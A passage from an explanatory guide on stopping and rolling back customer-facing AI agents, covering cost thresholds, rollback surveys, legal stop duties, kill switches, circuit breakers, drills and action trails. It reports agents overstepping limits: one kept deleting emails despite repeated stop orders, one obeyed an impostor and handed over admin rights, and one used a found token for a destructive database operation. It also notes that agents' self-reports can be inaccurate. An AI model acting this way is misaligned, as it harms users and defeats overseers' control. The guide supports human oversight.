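The retailer should stop if it can recover none of the money, but not if it can recover half. Two wrong refunds among the 50 would raise the probability to about 46%, high enough to justify stopping in either case. About five in six rollbacks made at a 17% probability would be needless. They would still be worth making when none of the money is recoverable, because about one in six would prevent a loss of $1,800.

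The firm can also wait for more evidence. If staff can read another 50 conversations within an hour, waiting risks that hour's $25, and stopping immediately makes sense only if the probability of a fault is above 300 ÷ 325, or 92%. Each delay has to produce new evidence, because 36 in a row would cost $900. Waiting is much riskier when the suspected fault is a leak of customer data, because one more hour could bring another disclosure.

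Stopping only part of the agent's work also lowers the threshold. If the retailer could switch off refunds alone, and an unnecessary switch-off cost $100, its threshold should be 10%.

### Where the formulas fail

Rare, catastrophic errors make p almost impossible to measure. Suppose the retailer's agent has a one in 100,000 chance per conversation of exposing the whole customer file, at a cost of $2 million. The expected loss over 1,500 conversations is $30,000, but in more than 98% of such periods nothing would happen. A firm that estimated p from those periods would get zero for both p and the expected loss. If it guessed p instead, a tenfold error would change the expected loss tenfold. For this sort of harm, the firm should stop the agent at the first credible warning. It should also remove the agent's access to the full file, since a rollback triggered by the exposure itself would come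 too late.

Other harms have no agreed price. Staff can calculate the cost of a refund, but they may disagree widely about the value of keeping a customer's medicine from reaching a stranger, or of keeping a promise made in the firm's name. A manager who wants to keep the agent running can choose a low figure to get that result from the formula. It is more honest to set such limits as counts, for example no known case of one customer's data reaching another, and to state that they are judgments.

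The formula also treats r as constant, although recovery often gets harder over time as customers spend the money or couriers collect parcels. It assumes that the harm ends when the agent stops, but the false policy note may continue to cause harm after that.

### How often firms report rolling back

Sinch (2026), a Stockholm company that sells communications infrastructure, announced in May that 74% of enterprises in a survey it paid for had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing AI agent because of a governance failure. Among those with "fully mature guardrails", the figure was 81%. According to Sinch's *About "The AI Production Paradox" research* (2026), the survey covered 2,527 decision-makers, recruited by an outside panel, at firms with at least 1,000 employees.

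It is unclear which firms the 74% covers. The press release refers to enterprises in general, while Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) refers to organisations that had deployed an agent. The survey also included firms that were only planning one, and just 62% of respondents, about 1,570, had an agent live. If the 74% applies only to firms with a live agent, about 1,160 reported a rollback, or 46% of the whole sample. If it applies to all respondents, about 1,870 did, and at least 300 of those had no agent live when they answered. That is possible if many firms had permanently withdrawn their agents. Sinch hasn't published how many respondents answered the question.

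Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) gives the question, which asked whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". The answers were:

- yes, because of leaked personal or other data: 31%;
- yes, because of hallucination (false statements by the model) or brand risk: 22%;
- yes, because of a lack of auditability: 16%;
- yes, for another governance reason: 4%;
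- no: 24%;
- don't know: 2%.

These figures add up to 99%, so the percentage for each cause is a share of all respondents, not just those who rolled back. Among those who rolled back, data leaks account for about 42%. Sinch confuses the two groups when it says that 16% of rollbacks can't be fully diagnosed. The question also doesn't distinguish a brief withdrawal from a permanent shutdown, sets no time limit and leaves out rollbacks for other reasons, such as poor sales. The answers therefore can't support the claim by CX Dive, a trade publication, that governance failures cause a clear majority of rollbacks. They also don't show how serious a fault had to be before a firm acted.

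Sinch attributes the 81% to better monitoring, which lets mature firms see failures that others miss. Greg Carlucci, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CX Dive that a high rollback rate was almost a positive, because firms learn from live use and want to get their agents right. A simpler possibility is that firms with mature guardrails have run more agents for longer and so had more chances to roll one back, since the question covered any past rollback. Sinch's finding that financial firms with the most mature guardrails are also furthest along in deployment fits this explanation. Firms may also have strengthened their guardrails after a rollback, or set lower thresholds. Because the survey took place at one point in time, it can't separate these explanations.

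The difference between 81% and 74% is also modest. It is smaller than the gap between technical leaders, 77% of whom reported rollbacks, and business leaders, 69% of whom did. Sinch is inconsistent about governance. The European edition of Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* reports a rollback rate of 70% and credits the region's "governance-first approach" with reducing incidents, but the North American edition reports an even lower rate, 63%.

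Sinch's preferred remedy is better communications infrastructure, which the company sells, as Carey (2026) notes in *New Sinch Data Reveals 74% of Enterprises Have Rolled Back AI Agents*. Sinch's main evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction with infrastructure and confidence in deployment. But confidence is a poor measure of success here, since Sinch also found that 75% of confident respondents had been through a rollback.

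*AI Rollback* (2026) reports a survey by the company CambrianEdge.ai in which 18% of organisations had rolled back or abandoned AI initiatives, a category much wider than customer-facing agents. IT Brew's *AI customer communications agents have a governance problem* cites a Gartner forecast that 40% of companies will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance failures. Gartner attributes these failures to firms applying the same controls to every agent, which leaves some agents too restricted and others not restricted enough.

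## Automatic triggers, human decisions and the authority to stop

A threshold has no effect until software or a person acts on it. A firm can let software stop the agent, let software pause it while a person decides what to do, or leave the decision to people who read reports. The choice affects how long a faulty agent keeps working and which mistakes the firm is likely to make.

### From signal to stop

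| Arrangement | Steps | Main delay | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | A measurement crosses a limit and software switches the agent off | Collecting enough cases for the measurement to move | Stopping a sound agent; missing harm that nobody measures |
| Automatic pause, then a human decision | Software pauses the agent and alerts an employee, who reads the cases and restarts the agent, restricts it or rolls it back | Waiting for the employee, with the agent already off | Restarting out of habit; leaving customers waiting |
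| Human decision from reports | Someone notices an error and reports it; an employee traces it to the agent and finds a manager with the authority to stop it | Every step, with the agent still working | Treating a pattern as a one-off; putting off the decision |

Slow decisions do much less harm when the agent is already off. Suppose the invented retailer's on-call manager takes two hours to answer an alert. If software has paused the agent, some customers wait two hours longer. If the agent is still running, it handles another 83 conversations, in which it would make about two wrong refunds, two or three unauthorised promises and five wrong address changes. The pause should therefore stay in place until somebody answers. Perez (2026) likewise argues in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people halt dangerous systems, that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself and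 then calls a person.

### Countable harm and misleading messages

Automatic triggers suit harm that is fast and easy to count. If an agent gets stuck in a loop and issues a refund every few seconds, no employee will react in time, but a daily cap on refunds will stop it without anyone judging whether a particular refund was right. The cap won't prevent harm that depends on what a message means. The invented retailer's 45 faulty emails were ordinary messages to the right customers, and only a reader who knew the firm's policy would have noticed that they promised a benefit it didn't allow.

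A case at Who Gives A Crap, a toilet paper company, shows the difficulty. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, the company told customers that prices would rise by a few dollars. A typo in one customer's email said that a subscription costing $66 for 48 rolls would change to $69.50 for 24 rolls, when the new price was still for 48. The true increase was about 5%, but the email implied that the price per roll would more than double. When the customer wrote back to ask, the company's AI agent confirmed the wrong figure. CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent* reports that the agent also apologised for "unclear messaging" while repeating the mistake.

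Counts of refunds or tool errors would not have revealed this fault. Mitchell notes that many vendors offer a second AI agent that checks replies before customers see them. Such a checker could have caught the error if it had compared the reply with the price list, but probably not if it had relied on the company's own email, which matched the agent's answer.

The company relied on a human decision. After the news outlet SmartCompany reported the incident, a spokesperson said that the company had "immediately shut down" the agent, sent the customer a correction and fixed the root cause. CXM adds that "immediately" meant once someone had flagged the error, so it is unclear from the statement how long the agent ran after its false reply. Mitchell doesn't say whether the shutdown came before or after SmartCompany contacted the company. The case shows that one complaint can be enough to justify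 a stop. But relying on complaints has a weakness. This customer's question went to the agent that was making the mistake, so a firm needs a way for such messages to reach a person.

People can also choose to stop only part of what an agent does. The supermarket chain Woolworths had given its agent, Olive, a script that made it talk about its mother. The University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026) reports that the company removed the script "as a result of customer feedback". Olive had also made pricing errors, but the article attributes these to a different problem, so removing the script would not have fixed them. Whoever orders a partial stop has to check that it covers the whole fault.

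### False alarms, repeated switching and reluctance

Suppose working versions of the invented retailer's agent issue an average of five refunds per 100 conversations, and an alarm goes off whenever a batch of 100 contains at least ten refunds. At ten batches a day, chance alone would cause about two false alarms a week. The faulty version averages seven refunds per 100 and would set off the alarm in about one batch in six, so catching it would take 15 hours on average. A higher limit would cause fewer false alarms but lengthen the wait.

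If each alarm shut the agent down for a day, staff would soon want to raise the limit or disable the alarm. If each alarm only paused refunds, an employee could read the ten cases in a few minutes and lift the pause. With the faulty version, about three of the ten refunds would be wrong. For noisy measurements like this one, a pause followed by a human decision is usually better than an automatic stop.

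Software that both stops and restarts an agent can end up switching it on and off repeatedly. For example, if the software pauses refunds when their count exceeds a limit, the count then falls because the agent is issuing none. If the software treats the lower count as a recovery, it turns refunds back on with the fault still present. Each cycle lets through more wrong refunds and may interrupt tasks halfway. A minimum waiting period helps, as does setting a lower limit for restarting than for stopping (hysteresis). Neither proves that the fault is gone, so after a second stop within, say, a day, only a person should be able to restart the agent.

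The opposite problem is that people may be reluctant to stop an agent. A manager who stops a profitable agent sees the lost work at once but never sees the errors that the stop prevented. Perez observes that whoever profits from a system may have little incentive to interrupt it. People also fail to stop when they have no financial reason to hesitate. Pilots abandoned only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules required them to abandon every one, according to a Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites.

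People are more likely to hesitate before stopping a system that is usually reliable. Perez explains that people who watch a process that rarely needs them become less vigilant and tend to defer to the machine even when it is wrong. The retailer could counter this by occasionally adding known errors to the cases its employees review and checking whether they pause the agent. It should also give the authority to stop the agent to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on how many conversations the agent handles.

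### How often harmful systems are stopped

Perez also studied how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez settled some disagreements himself and resolved the rest with rules he had registered beforehand. Where those rules gave no answer, he chose the classification less favourable to his argument. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

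In 972 of these, or 80%, he found no stop. Of the 241 stops, 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system, and the rest were decisions by companies, regulators, courts or infrastructure providers. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop, so the shutdown at Who Gives A Crap might not have qualified.

In 340 of the 972 incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but lacked some element, usually legal or institutional authority (506 incidents) rather than technology (126). For agentic systems, however, the missing element was usually technology (30 of 35 incidents). But those 30 involved 15 vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents, so they are weak evidence about customer-service agents. A retailer can usually cut off an agent's access to its payment system, whereas stopping a moving car safely requires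 the car to detect the hazard.

The 80% figure doesn't measure how often firms fail to stop faulty agents, because the database contains reported incidents and a stop that prevents harm is less likely to appear in it. The classifications are also uncertain. In 80% of incidents the models agreed on what stopped the system, and in 60% they agreed on feasibility. Perez resolved the disagreements. He also rechecked 24 harder incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the classifications of five.

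The overall no-stop rate is fairly stable: it was 82.6% among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically. The reasons for the missing stops are less certain. One rule classified harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, which raised the legal share. Perez did not register the breakdown by autonomy in advance, and autonomy was among the least reliable classifications. The models also disagreed in 273 of the 972 incidents about whether a stop was available or merely possible, so the figure of 340 unused stops is rough.

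### Legal duties to be able to stop

Few AI laws require anyone to be able to stop a system. Perez surveyed forty governance instruments, including laws, technical standards and company policies, and found binding stopping requirements in seven: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's AI law, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules and one Californian law. Only the EU Act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws cover stopping an AI system in operation. The other four apply to a service or its use. The survey isn't exhaustive and excludes sector laws such as vehicle codes. It counts each of 13 American state laws on companion chatbots as a separate instrument, and none has a stopping requirement, so the proportion of seven in forty partly reflects how Perez counted.

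Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system (broadly, the company that supplies it) must design it so that its overseers can intervene or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it can take on the provider's duties.

The deployer, the firm using the system, must assign people to oversee it, retain the automatic logs it controls and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26(5) requires it to suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the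 importer or distributor and the authorities.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. It also notes that only some agents are high-risk. An agent qualifies if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as access to education. An agent that selects university applicants would probably qualify, but the invented retailer's agent probably would not.

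The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Item MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate AI systems to be "in place and applied". The framework is voluntary, so firms have no deadline to comply.

Even where the EU duties will apply, they leave much for the firm to decide. Perez notes that the Act does not define a safe state or specify who may authorise a return to service. The deployer judges for itself whether there is reason to suspend, using the provider's instructions. The duties to inform others don't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

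### Who may stop the agent and who may restart it

A firm can make pausing easy and restarting harder, because a needless pause usually does less harm than a premature restart. Similarly, under California's refinery rules, adopted after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant, any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. The invented retailer could go further and let support staff pause the agent themselves.

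| Decision | Who may take it | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|
| Pause refunds, emails or record changes | Any support employee, or software when a limit is passed | The on-call manager and the staff taking over those tasks |
| Withdraw the whole agent or restore an earlier version | The on-call manager, without further approval | Support staff, the owners of the payment and customer systems, and the agent's supplier |
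| Restart after a confirmed fault | A named manager, after someone outside the agent's development team has checked the evidence | Everyone who was told about the stop |

The on-call manager should also make sure someone confirms the stop and preserves the logs. If an outside company runs part of the agent, the contract should specify who at that company can stop it, during what hours and how quickly. Perez found no governance instrument that requires firms sharing an agentic system to cooperate on a stop.

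Staff should give the order to stop through a control that verifies their identity, because an agent may obey the wrong person. In a case that Perez cites, a stranger changed their display name to that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. It did so, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to the stranger.

A withdrawal by Anthropic offers one example of how to restart an AI system. In June 2026, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after someone demonstrated a way around the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then trained a classifier, a program that filters requests, to block the demonstrated method. The government validated the fix and access returned in stages, with Fable 5 available worldwide again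 on 1 July. Anthropic disputed the need for the order, and the case concerned whole models rather than one firm's agent. But the same sequence of identifying the fault, fixing it, having someone else check the fix and restoring access gradually would suit a retailer.

Before the hypothetical retailer restarts its agent, staff should be able to explain why the agent issued the wrong refunds, made the false promises and changed the addresses. They should then test the corrected version on the conversations that went wrong and on similar cases it hasn't seen, with its tools disconnected so that it can't pay or email anyone. They also have to deal with the false policy note in shared memory. If they can't find the cause of the wrong refunds, they could bring the agent back without its refund tool.

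The corrected version can then take a small share of real conversations while staff check every refund. Suppose they check 300 conversations and allow at most two wrong refunds. A version that still issued wrong refunds in 2% of conversations would pass about 6% of the time, while a sound version, with wrong refunds in 0.5% of conversations, would pass about 81% of the time. If no wrong refunds were allowed, the sound version would pass only 22% of the time. At 5% of the retailer's traffic, checking 300 conversations would take six days, and a version that failed could stay at that share while staff checked more.

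## How kill switches, circuit breakers and feature flags stop an agent

A kill switch is a control outside the agent that stops it from acting, whatever the agent outputs, so it works even when the agent is malfunctioning. A message telling the agent to stop only adds to the text that the model reads, and the model may continue anyway.

### Deleted emails at a Meta researcher's home

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, asked an agent to suggest emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to wait for her approval. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model run commands on a user's computer and accounts. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explained that her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens a long session to make room for more text. The agent lost the instruction to wait and started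 deleting emails.

Yue's screenshot shows that she told the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m.: "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands to delete old mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes her as saying that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

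The evidence comes from Yue herself, and the website AIChief reports that TechCrunch could not independently verify the incident. She had little reason to invent it, though. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she called it a "rookie mistake" to move from a small test inbox to her real one with only a prompt as a safeguard.

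OpenClaw (2026) soon expanded the list of phrases that stop a run. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", which match two of Yue's messages, although the release notes don't mention her case. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, a message now stops a run only if it consists entirely of a listed phrase. By default, OpenClaw passes other messages sent during a run to the model as guidance at its next step, without interrupting tool calls already under way. A user who typed "stop deleting my emails" would therefore probably have to rely on the model to comply.

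### Placing the control where actions happen

A firm can route every tool call through a gateway, a program between the agent and the payment, email and customer systems. Before forwarding a refund request, the gateway checks a feature flag, a setting that turns a capability on or off without releasing new code. If the flag is off, the gateway blocks every refund request the agent sends.

AI Engineer's *Agents Need Feature Flags* (2026), a write-up of a talk by the engineer Sachin Gupta, explains how a feature flag check can fail. If the software reads the flag only when a conversation starts, changing the flag doesn't affect conversations already open. A sub-agent, which another agent starts to handle part of a task, may also bypass the check by calling tools directly. Gupta recommends checking the flag before each tool call and sending every sub-agent through the same gateway.

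The agent must also have no other way to reach the payment system. Gupta describes an incident in which an agent reportedly found an access token (a digital pass to another system) in an unrelated file and used it for a destructive database operation. The hypothetical retailer should keep its payment credentials in the gateway, where the agent can't read them. It should also set a refund limit in the payment system itself, in case the gateway fails.

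### The order of a full stop

Suppose the invented retailer's on-call manager withdraws the agent at 3 p.m. A full stop has six steps, and one command should start the first two together:

1. Refuse new tasks.
2. Block tool calls and revoke the agent's credentials.
3. Hold queues, cancel scheduled jobs and end sub-agents.
4. Settle each in-flight task, meaning one that the agent has begun but not finished.
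5. Preserve the logs.
6. Restore the old version.

To refuse new tasks, the retailer sends new customers to its staff or to a contact form. This fails if customers can still reach the agent another way, such as through a shared email address. It also doesn't affect conversations that are already open, so the retailer must block the agent's tool calls at the same time.

The block works only if the gateway receives the new setting. If the gateway can't reach the flag service, it may keep using the last value, which was "allowed". The retailer could make the gateway refuse refunds whenever it loses contact, but then every brief outage would send refunds to staff. As a compromise, the permission could expire after a minute unless the flag service renews it. Short interruptions would then have no effect, and a longer one would stop refunds but could leave order look-ups working.

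Revoking credentials protects against calls that bypass the gateway, but it may not work at once. Many access tokens carry their own expiry time, and the receiving system accepts them until then without checking with the service that issued them. A one-hour token issued at 2:50 would still work until 3:50, even though the agent couldn't get a new one. The retailer can use tokens that last five minutes, or suspend the agent's account in the payment system. The agent also needs its own credentials. If it shares a key with the online checkout, revoking that key also stops sales, so the manager may hesitate to do it.

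Other software may still carry out work that the agent has handed over. If the mail system holds outgoing emails for ten minutes, one written at 2:58 will leave at 3:08 unless somebody holds the queue. Staff should hold these messages rather than delete them, since some may be correct and all of them are evidence. Blocked refunds also need care, because a retry queue may resend them as soon as somebody lifts the block.

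Sub-agents may also start running again after someone stops them. OpenClaw automatically resumes recently interrupted sub-agents when its central program restarts, so restarting the system isn't a reliable way to stop them. Staff have to turn off automatic recovery first.

When an agent is stopped mid-task, the gateway should refuse new calls but let any call that has already reached the payment system finish. Cutting the connection can leave staff unsure whether the customer received the money. They should look up the payment before sending it again. Finishing or compensating for half-done work can wait until the agent has stopped.

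The records to preserve include conversations, tool calls, replies from other systems, the agent's configuration and a copy of its memory. Some of these may disappear when staff kill a process or restore the old version. The logging program also needs its own credentials, because if it shares the agent's, revoking them may end the record of the stop. But staff should not delay blocking the agent to make copies.

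The retailer should restore the old version only after this, initially with its tools off. AWS's five-minute target covers this last step, so a firm could meet it while a sub-agent is still issuing refunds.

### Knight Capital's attempted fix

Reverting the code while a system is still acting can make the damage worse. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how this happened at the stockbroker Knight in 2012. The case involved conventional trading software rather than AI, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

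Knight had written new code for its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The code reused a flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the part that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest Power Peg afterward. A technician copied the new router code to only seven of the eight servers.

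On 1 August 2012, the reused flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending orders to the market for customer orders that were already complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, so the same flag activated Power Peg on those servers too.

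The SEC found that this worsened the problem but did not estimate how much it added to the loss of more than $460 million. Disconnecting the router first would have stopped further orders, whatever the staff then did to the code. The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate control just before orders left the firm and no clear guidance on when staff should disconnect a faulty system. Senior staff had watched large positions build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges.

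An old version of an agent can be dangerous for a similar reason. Suppose the invented retailer's refund tool used to take amounts in cents and now takes dollars. The old agent would enter 6,000 for a $60 refund, and the tool would pay $6,000. Staff can check for this mismatch if they restore the agent with its tools off.

### Stopping part of the work

Feature flags also let a firm turn off part of an agent's work.

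| Control | At the invented retailer | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one tool | Staff issue all refunds | The agent promises a refund it can't make |
| Lower a spending limit | Refunds above $30 go to staff | The agent makes small wrong refunds, or several on one order |
| Allow reading only | The agent looks up orders and answers questions | It gives false answers or reveals personal data |
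| Allow drafts only | An employee checks and sends each email | The employee misses an error |
| Switch off one customer group | Staff serve customers whose parcels ship today | The fault continues for everyone else |

A spending limit should cap the total refunded per order or customer as well as the size of each refund. Otherwise an agent could still wrongly refund $60 by issuing two $30 refunds.

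When staff disable a tool, the agent also needs to be able to continue the conversation truthfully. In a demonstration from the AI Engineer talk, an operator turns off email mid-conversation, and the agent tells the customer that it can't send emails but offers to draft one. Turning off email prevents the agent from sending the message, but the draft could still be inaccurate.

If the retailer had disabled only refunds, its agent would have kept sending faulty emails and making faulty address changes. If staff have found one error but don't yet know its cause, restricting the agent to read-only access is a safer first step.

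Flags can also interfere with each other. Five on-off flags allow 32 combinations, and an agent may behave badly in one that nobody has tried. Gupta recommends testing the combinations that staff could actually select. He also warns that a cache, which stores earlier replies for reuse, may keep serving replies based on the old prompt after someone changes the flag.

### A circuit breaker for refunds

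A circuit breaker blocks a class of actions automatically once a count or total passes a limit, then tests whether to allow them again. Its three states take their names from electrical circuits, in which current flows only when the circuit is closed:

- Closed: the agent can issue refunds while the breaker keeps count.
- Open: the breaker blocks the agent's refunds and sends the requests to staff.
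- Half-open: the breaker allows a few trial refunds, whose results determine whether it closes or opens again.

Software engineers normally use circuit breakers to protect programs from another service that has crashed or slowed down, so the breakers count failed calls. At the invented retailer, such a breaker would not have tripped, because the payment system successfully processed all 30 wrong refunds. A breaker for refunds must also count policy violations and total the amount refunded.

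A working version of the agent pays out about $125 an hour, at five refunds per 100 conversations and an assumed average of $60 per refund. The retailer sets the breaker to open if a refund request would take the past hour's total above $500.

| Time | Request | Hour's total if paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | $60 | $60 | Closed: the system pays |
| 10:20 | $150 | $210 | Closed: the system pays |
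| 10:31 | $140 | $350 | Closed: the system pays |
| 10:44 | $120 | $470 | Closed: the system pays |
| 10:52 | $80 | $550 | The breaker opens and sends the request to staff |
| 11:10 | $25 | – | Open: the request goes to staff |
| 13:00 | $60 | – | Half-open: an employee checks the trial refund before payment |

The breaker has to add the requested amount to the total before the payment goes out, or it would detect the excess only after paying the $80. All conversations must share one total, since a separate total for each would rarely reach $500. The breaker also has to reserve each amount as it approves it. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together when the total is $470 could each fit under the limit but exceed it when combined.

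This limit would catch a runaway loop but not the retailer's slower fault, because the faulty version pays out only about $175 an hour. Counting policy violations is a better way to detect that fault. Suppose software compares each refund with the order, recognises half of all wrong refunds and blocks them. If a sound version attempts a wrong refund in one conversation in 200, the software will find an average of 1.25 violations in 12 hours, compared with five for the faulty version.

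If the breaker opens at the fifth violation and restarts its count every 12 hours, it has a 56% chance of catching the faulty version in the first 12 hours and a 91% chance within 36 hours. A sound version would trigger it about once every two months. These figures assume that the errors occur independently and at a steady rate.

The half-open state is less useful for an agent than for an overloaded service, which may recover if left alone. A bad prompt will be just as bad after half an hour, and a few trial refunds may not reveal the problem. About two in seven of the faulty version's refunds are wrong, so it has a 19% chance of getting five trials in a row right. A sound version, with one wrong refund in ten, has only a 59% chance. With ten trials, the chances fall to 3% for the faulty version and 35% for the sound one. The breaker therefore shouldn't close until somebody has read the cases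 and found out why it opened.

### Surveys of firms' ability to stop AI

WRITER (2026), which sells an agent platform, reported that 35% of executives "aren't very confident" they could "pull the plug" on an agent that was causing financial or reputational damage. The survey, run with the research firm Workplace Intelligence between December 2025 and January 2026, included 1,200 executives at companies that permit generative AI.

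The 35% measures executives' confidence rather than their ability to pull the plug, but WRITER's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports it as the share who "couldn't immediately" do so. WRITER's *The invisible crisis in enterprise AI* (2026) puts the share of executives who "can't stop" a rogue agent at 23%. These might be the least confident of the 35%, but WRITER doesn't explain the difference. Its pages also differ on which countries the survey covered. The press release lists Ireland and the Benelux countries, while the later page omits them and adds Australia.

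ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security professionals, asked more than 3,400 of them how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. 56% didn't know, 32% said within an hour and 7% said longer. Among European respondents, 59% didn't know and 21% said within half an hour. The poll covered AI systems in general, and an auditor may not know what an operations team can do, but a firm might still expect these people to know the answer.

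Only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly, according to ISACA. This figure is more informative than the confidence figures because it concerns what firms have done.

### Timing a stop in a drill

Time to stop is the time from the order to stop until the agent's last action takes effect. Firms should measure it separately from detection and restoration, because a fast restoration can hide a slow stop in a combined figure. They should keep timing after the dashboard shows "off", since that shows only that someone has changed the setting.

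The invented retailer could test this with dummy customers and a harmless action, such as writing the current time to a test record every five seconds. It sets up the action through every route the agent can use, including open conversations, sub-agents, queued emails and direct calls with a token issued just before the drill. An employee then gives the order to stop, and others check the receiving systems for the last entry from each route. They have to keep watching until the longest-lived token has expired and the start time of the next scheduled job has passed.

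Suppose the last actions arrive 4 seconds after the order in an open conversation, 20 seconds after from a sub-agent, 9 minutes after from the email queue and 52 minutes after through the old token. The time to stop is 52 minutes, because the agent could still reach a business system until then. The average, about 15 minutes, would hide that delay. Because the test acts every five seconds, each measurement could be up to five seconds too short.

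Gupta suggests a target of under five minutes for a shutdown. In a simulation from the AI Engineer talk, an alert arrives 15 seconds into a runaway loop, an operator uses the kill switch at 22 seconds and the agents stop at 26. The simulated operator takes only seven seconds to respond. A real drill should include the time needed to reach the on-call manager, log in and find the right switch. Some drills should take place at night or with the flag service disconnected.

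With the retailer's slow fault, a five-minute delay costs about $4 in wrong refunds. A loop that issued a $60 refund every two seconds would cost $1,800 in one minute, so the drill should also check that the circuit breaker opens automatically.

A switch that worked when installed may fail after the system changes. AWS recommends rehearsing rollbacks every quarter, and the retailer could use those rehearsals to measure how long a full stop takes. It should also repeat the drill whenever the agent gains a new tool, because each tool may give the agent a way to act that the existing switch doesn't cover.

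## Finding out what the agent did

Once the agent has stopped, staff need an action trail to find out what it did and whom it affected. An action trail is the linked record of what an agent read, decided, called and changed, and under whose authority. Not every firm has one. In the Sinch survey, 16% of respondents attributed a rollback to a lack of auditability.

### Contents of an action trail

Suppose a customer of the invented retailer asks the agent to send one order to her sister, and the agent changes the customer's permanent address instead. A complete entry would hold the following:

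| Item | In the invented case | Why staff need it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent version | Version 14, with a saved copy of its full configuration | To separate its actions from those of other versions |
| Task | Conversation 812 | To join entries from different systems |
| User and delegated authority | The logged-in customer; the agent may edit only her record | To see whether anyone had authorised the change |
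| Data read | Her order, her customer record, one note from shared memory | To find what may have misled the agent |
| Tool call with arguments | "Change address", her customer number, the sister's address | To see what the agent asked for |
| Result | Success at 14:07 | To tell a completed change from a failed attempt |
| Affected record | Her address, with the old and new values | To repair it |
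| Links to sub-agents and later steps | A sub-agent booked a courier, who collected another parcel at 16:30 | To find further effects |

Most firms keep some of this in separate places, but no single source is enough. The chat transcript shows the customer's request and a reply such as "I've updated your address", which doesn't prove that the database changed. The tool log shows the call and its result but not the request, so a reader can't tell whether the change was the right one. The database log may hold the old address, but it doesn't show which conversation led to the change.

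Staff can join the three records only if each carries the same task number. Matching them by time is unreliable when several conversations are open at once.

Asking the agent what it did doesn't supply the missing information. The model generates a new answer, possibly from a shortened or incomplete record of the conversation. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks such self-reports as the weakest links in a record, because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions. A "reason for refund" field that the agent fills in is also a self-report. It may suggest where to look, but staff should check it against records made by other software.

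### Tracing the blast radius

The blast radius covers all people, records, payments and systems that a faulty version affected, directly or through later steps. Staff can find it in four steps:

1. List every action of the faulty version, whether or not it looks wrong.
2. For each item it wrote, such as a note or a customer record, find everything that later read the item, including other agent versions, other programs and employees.
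3. Add what those readers then wrote, sent or paid, and repeat the second step for each new item.
4. End a branch where the reader took no further action, or where its action did not depend on the item.

The invented retailer's faulty version issued seven refunds per 100 conversations, or about 105 in total. As a first step, staff have to check all of them to find the 30 wrong ones.

The false policy note spreads further. Suppose the faulty version begins promising customers with late parcels 20% off their next order, a discount that doesn't exist. It sends nine such emails in its first 12 hours and then saves the "policy" to shared memory. In the remaining 24 hours, it reads the note in 50 conversations and ends 36 of them with an email promising the discount. These 36 and the first nine make up all 45 emails.

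The retailer then restores the old version but doesn't find the note for another day. In that time, the agent reads the note in 30 conversations and makes the same promise in 12 of them. A nightly program has also copied the note into a summary of delivery policies. The agent reads only the summary in another 20 conversations and makes the promise in eight of them. The blast radius now includes 65 customers with a false promise, 20 of whom dealt only with the old version.

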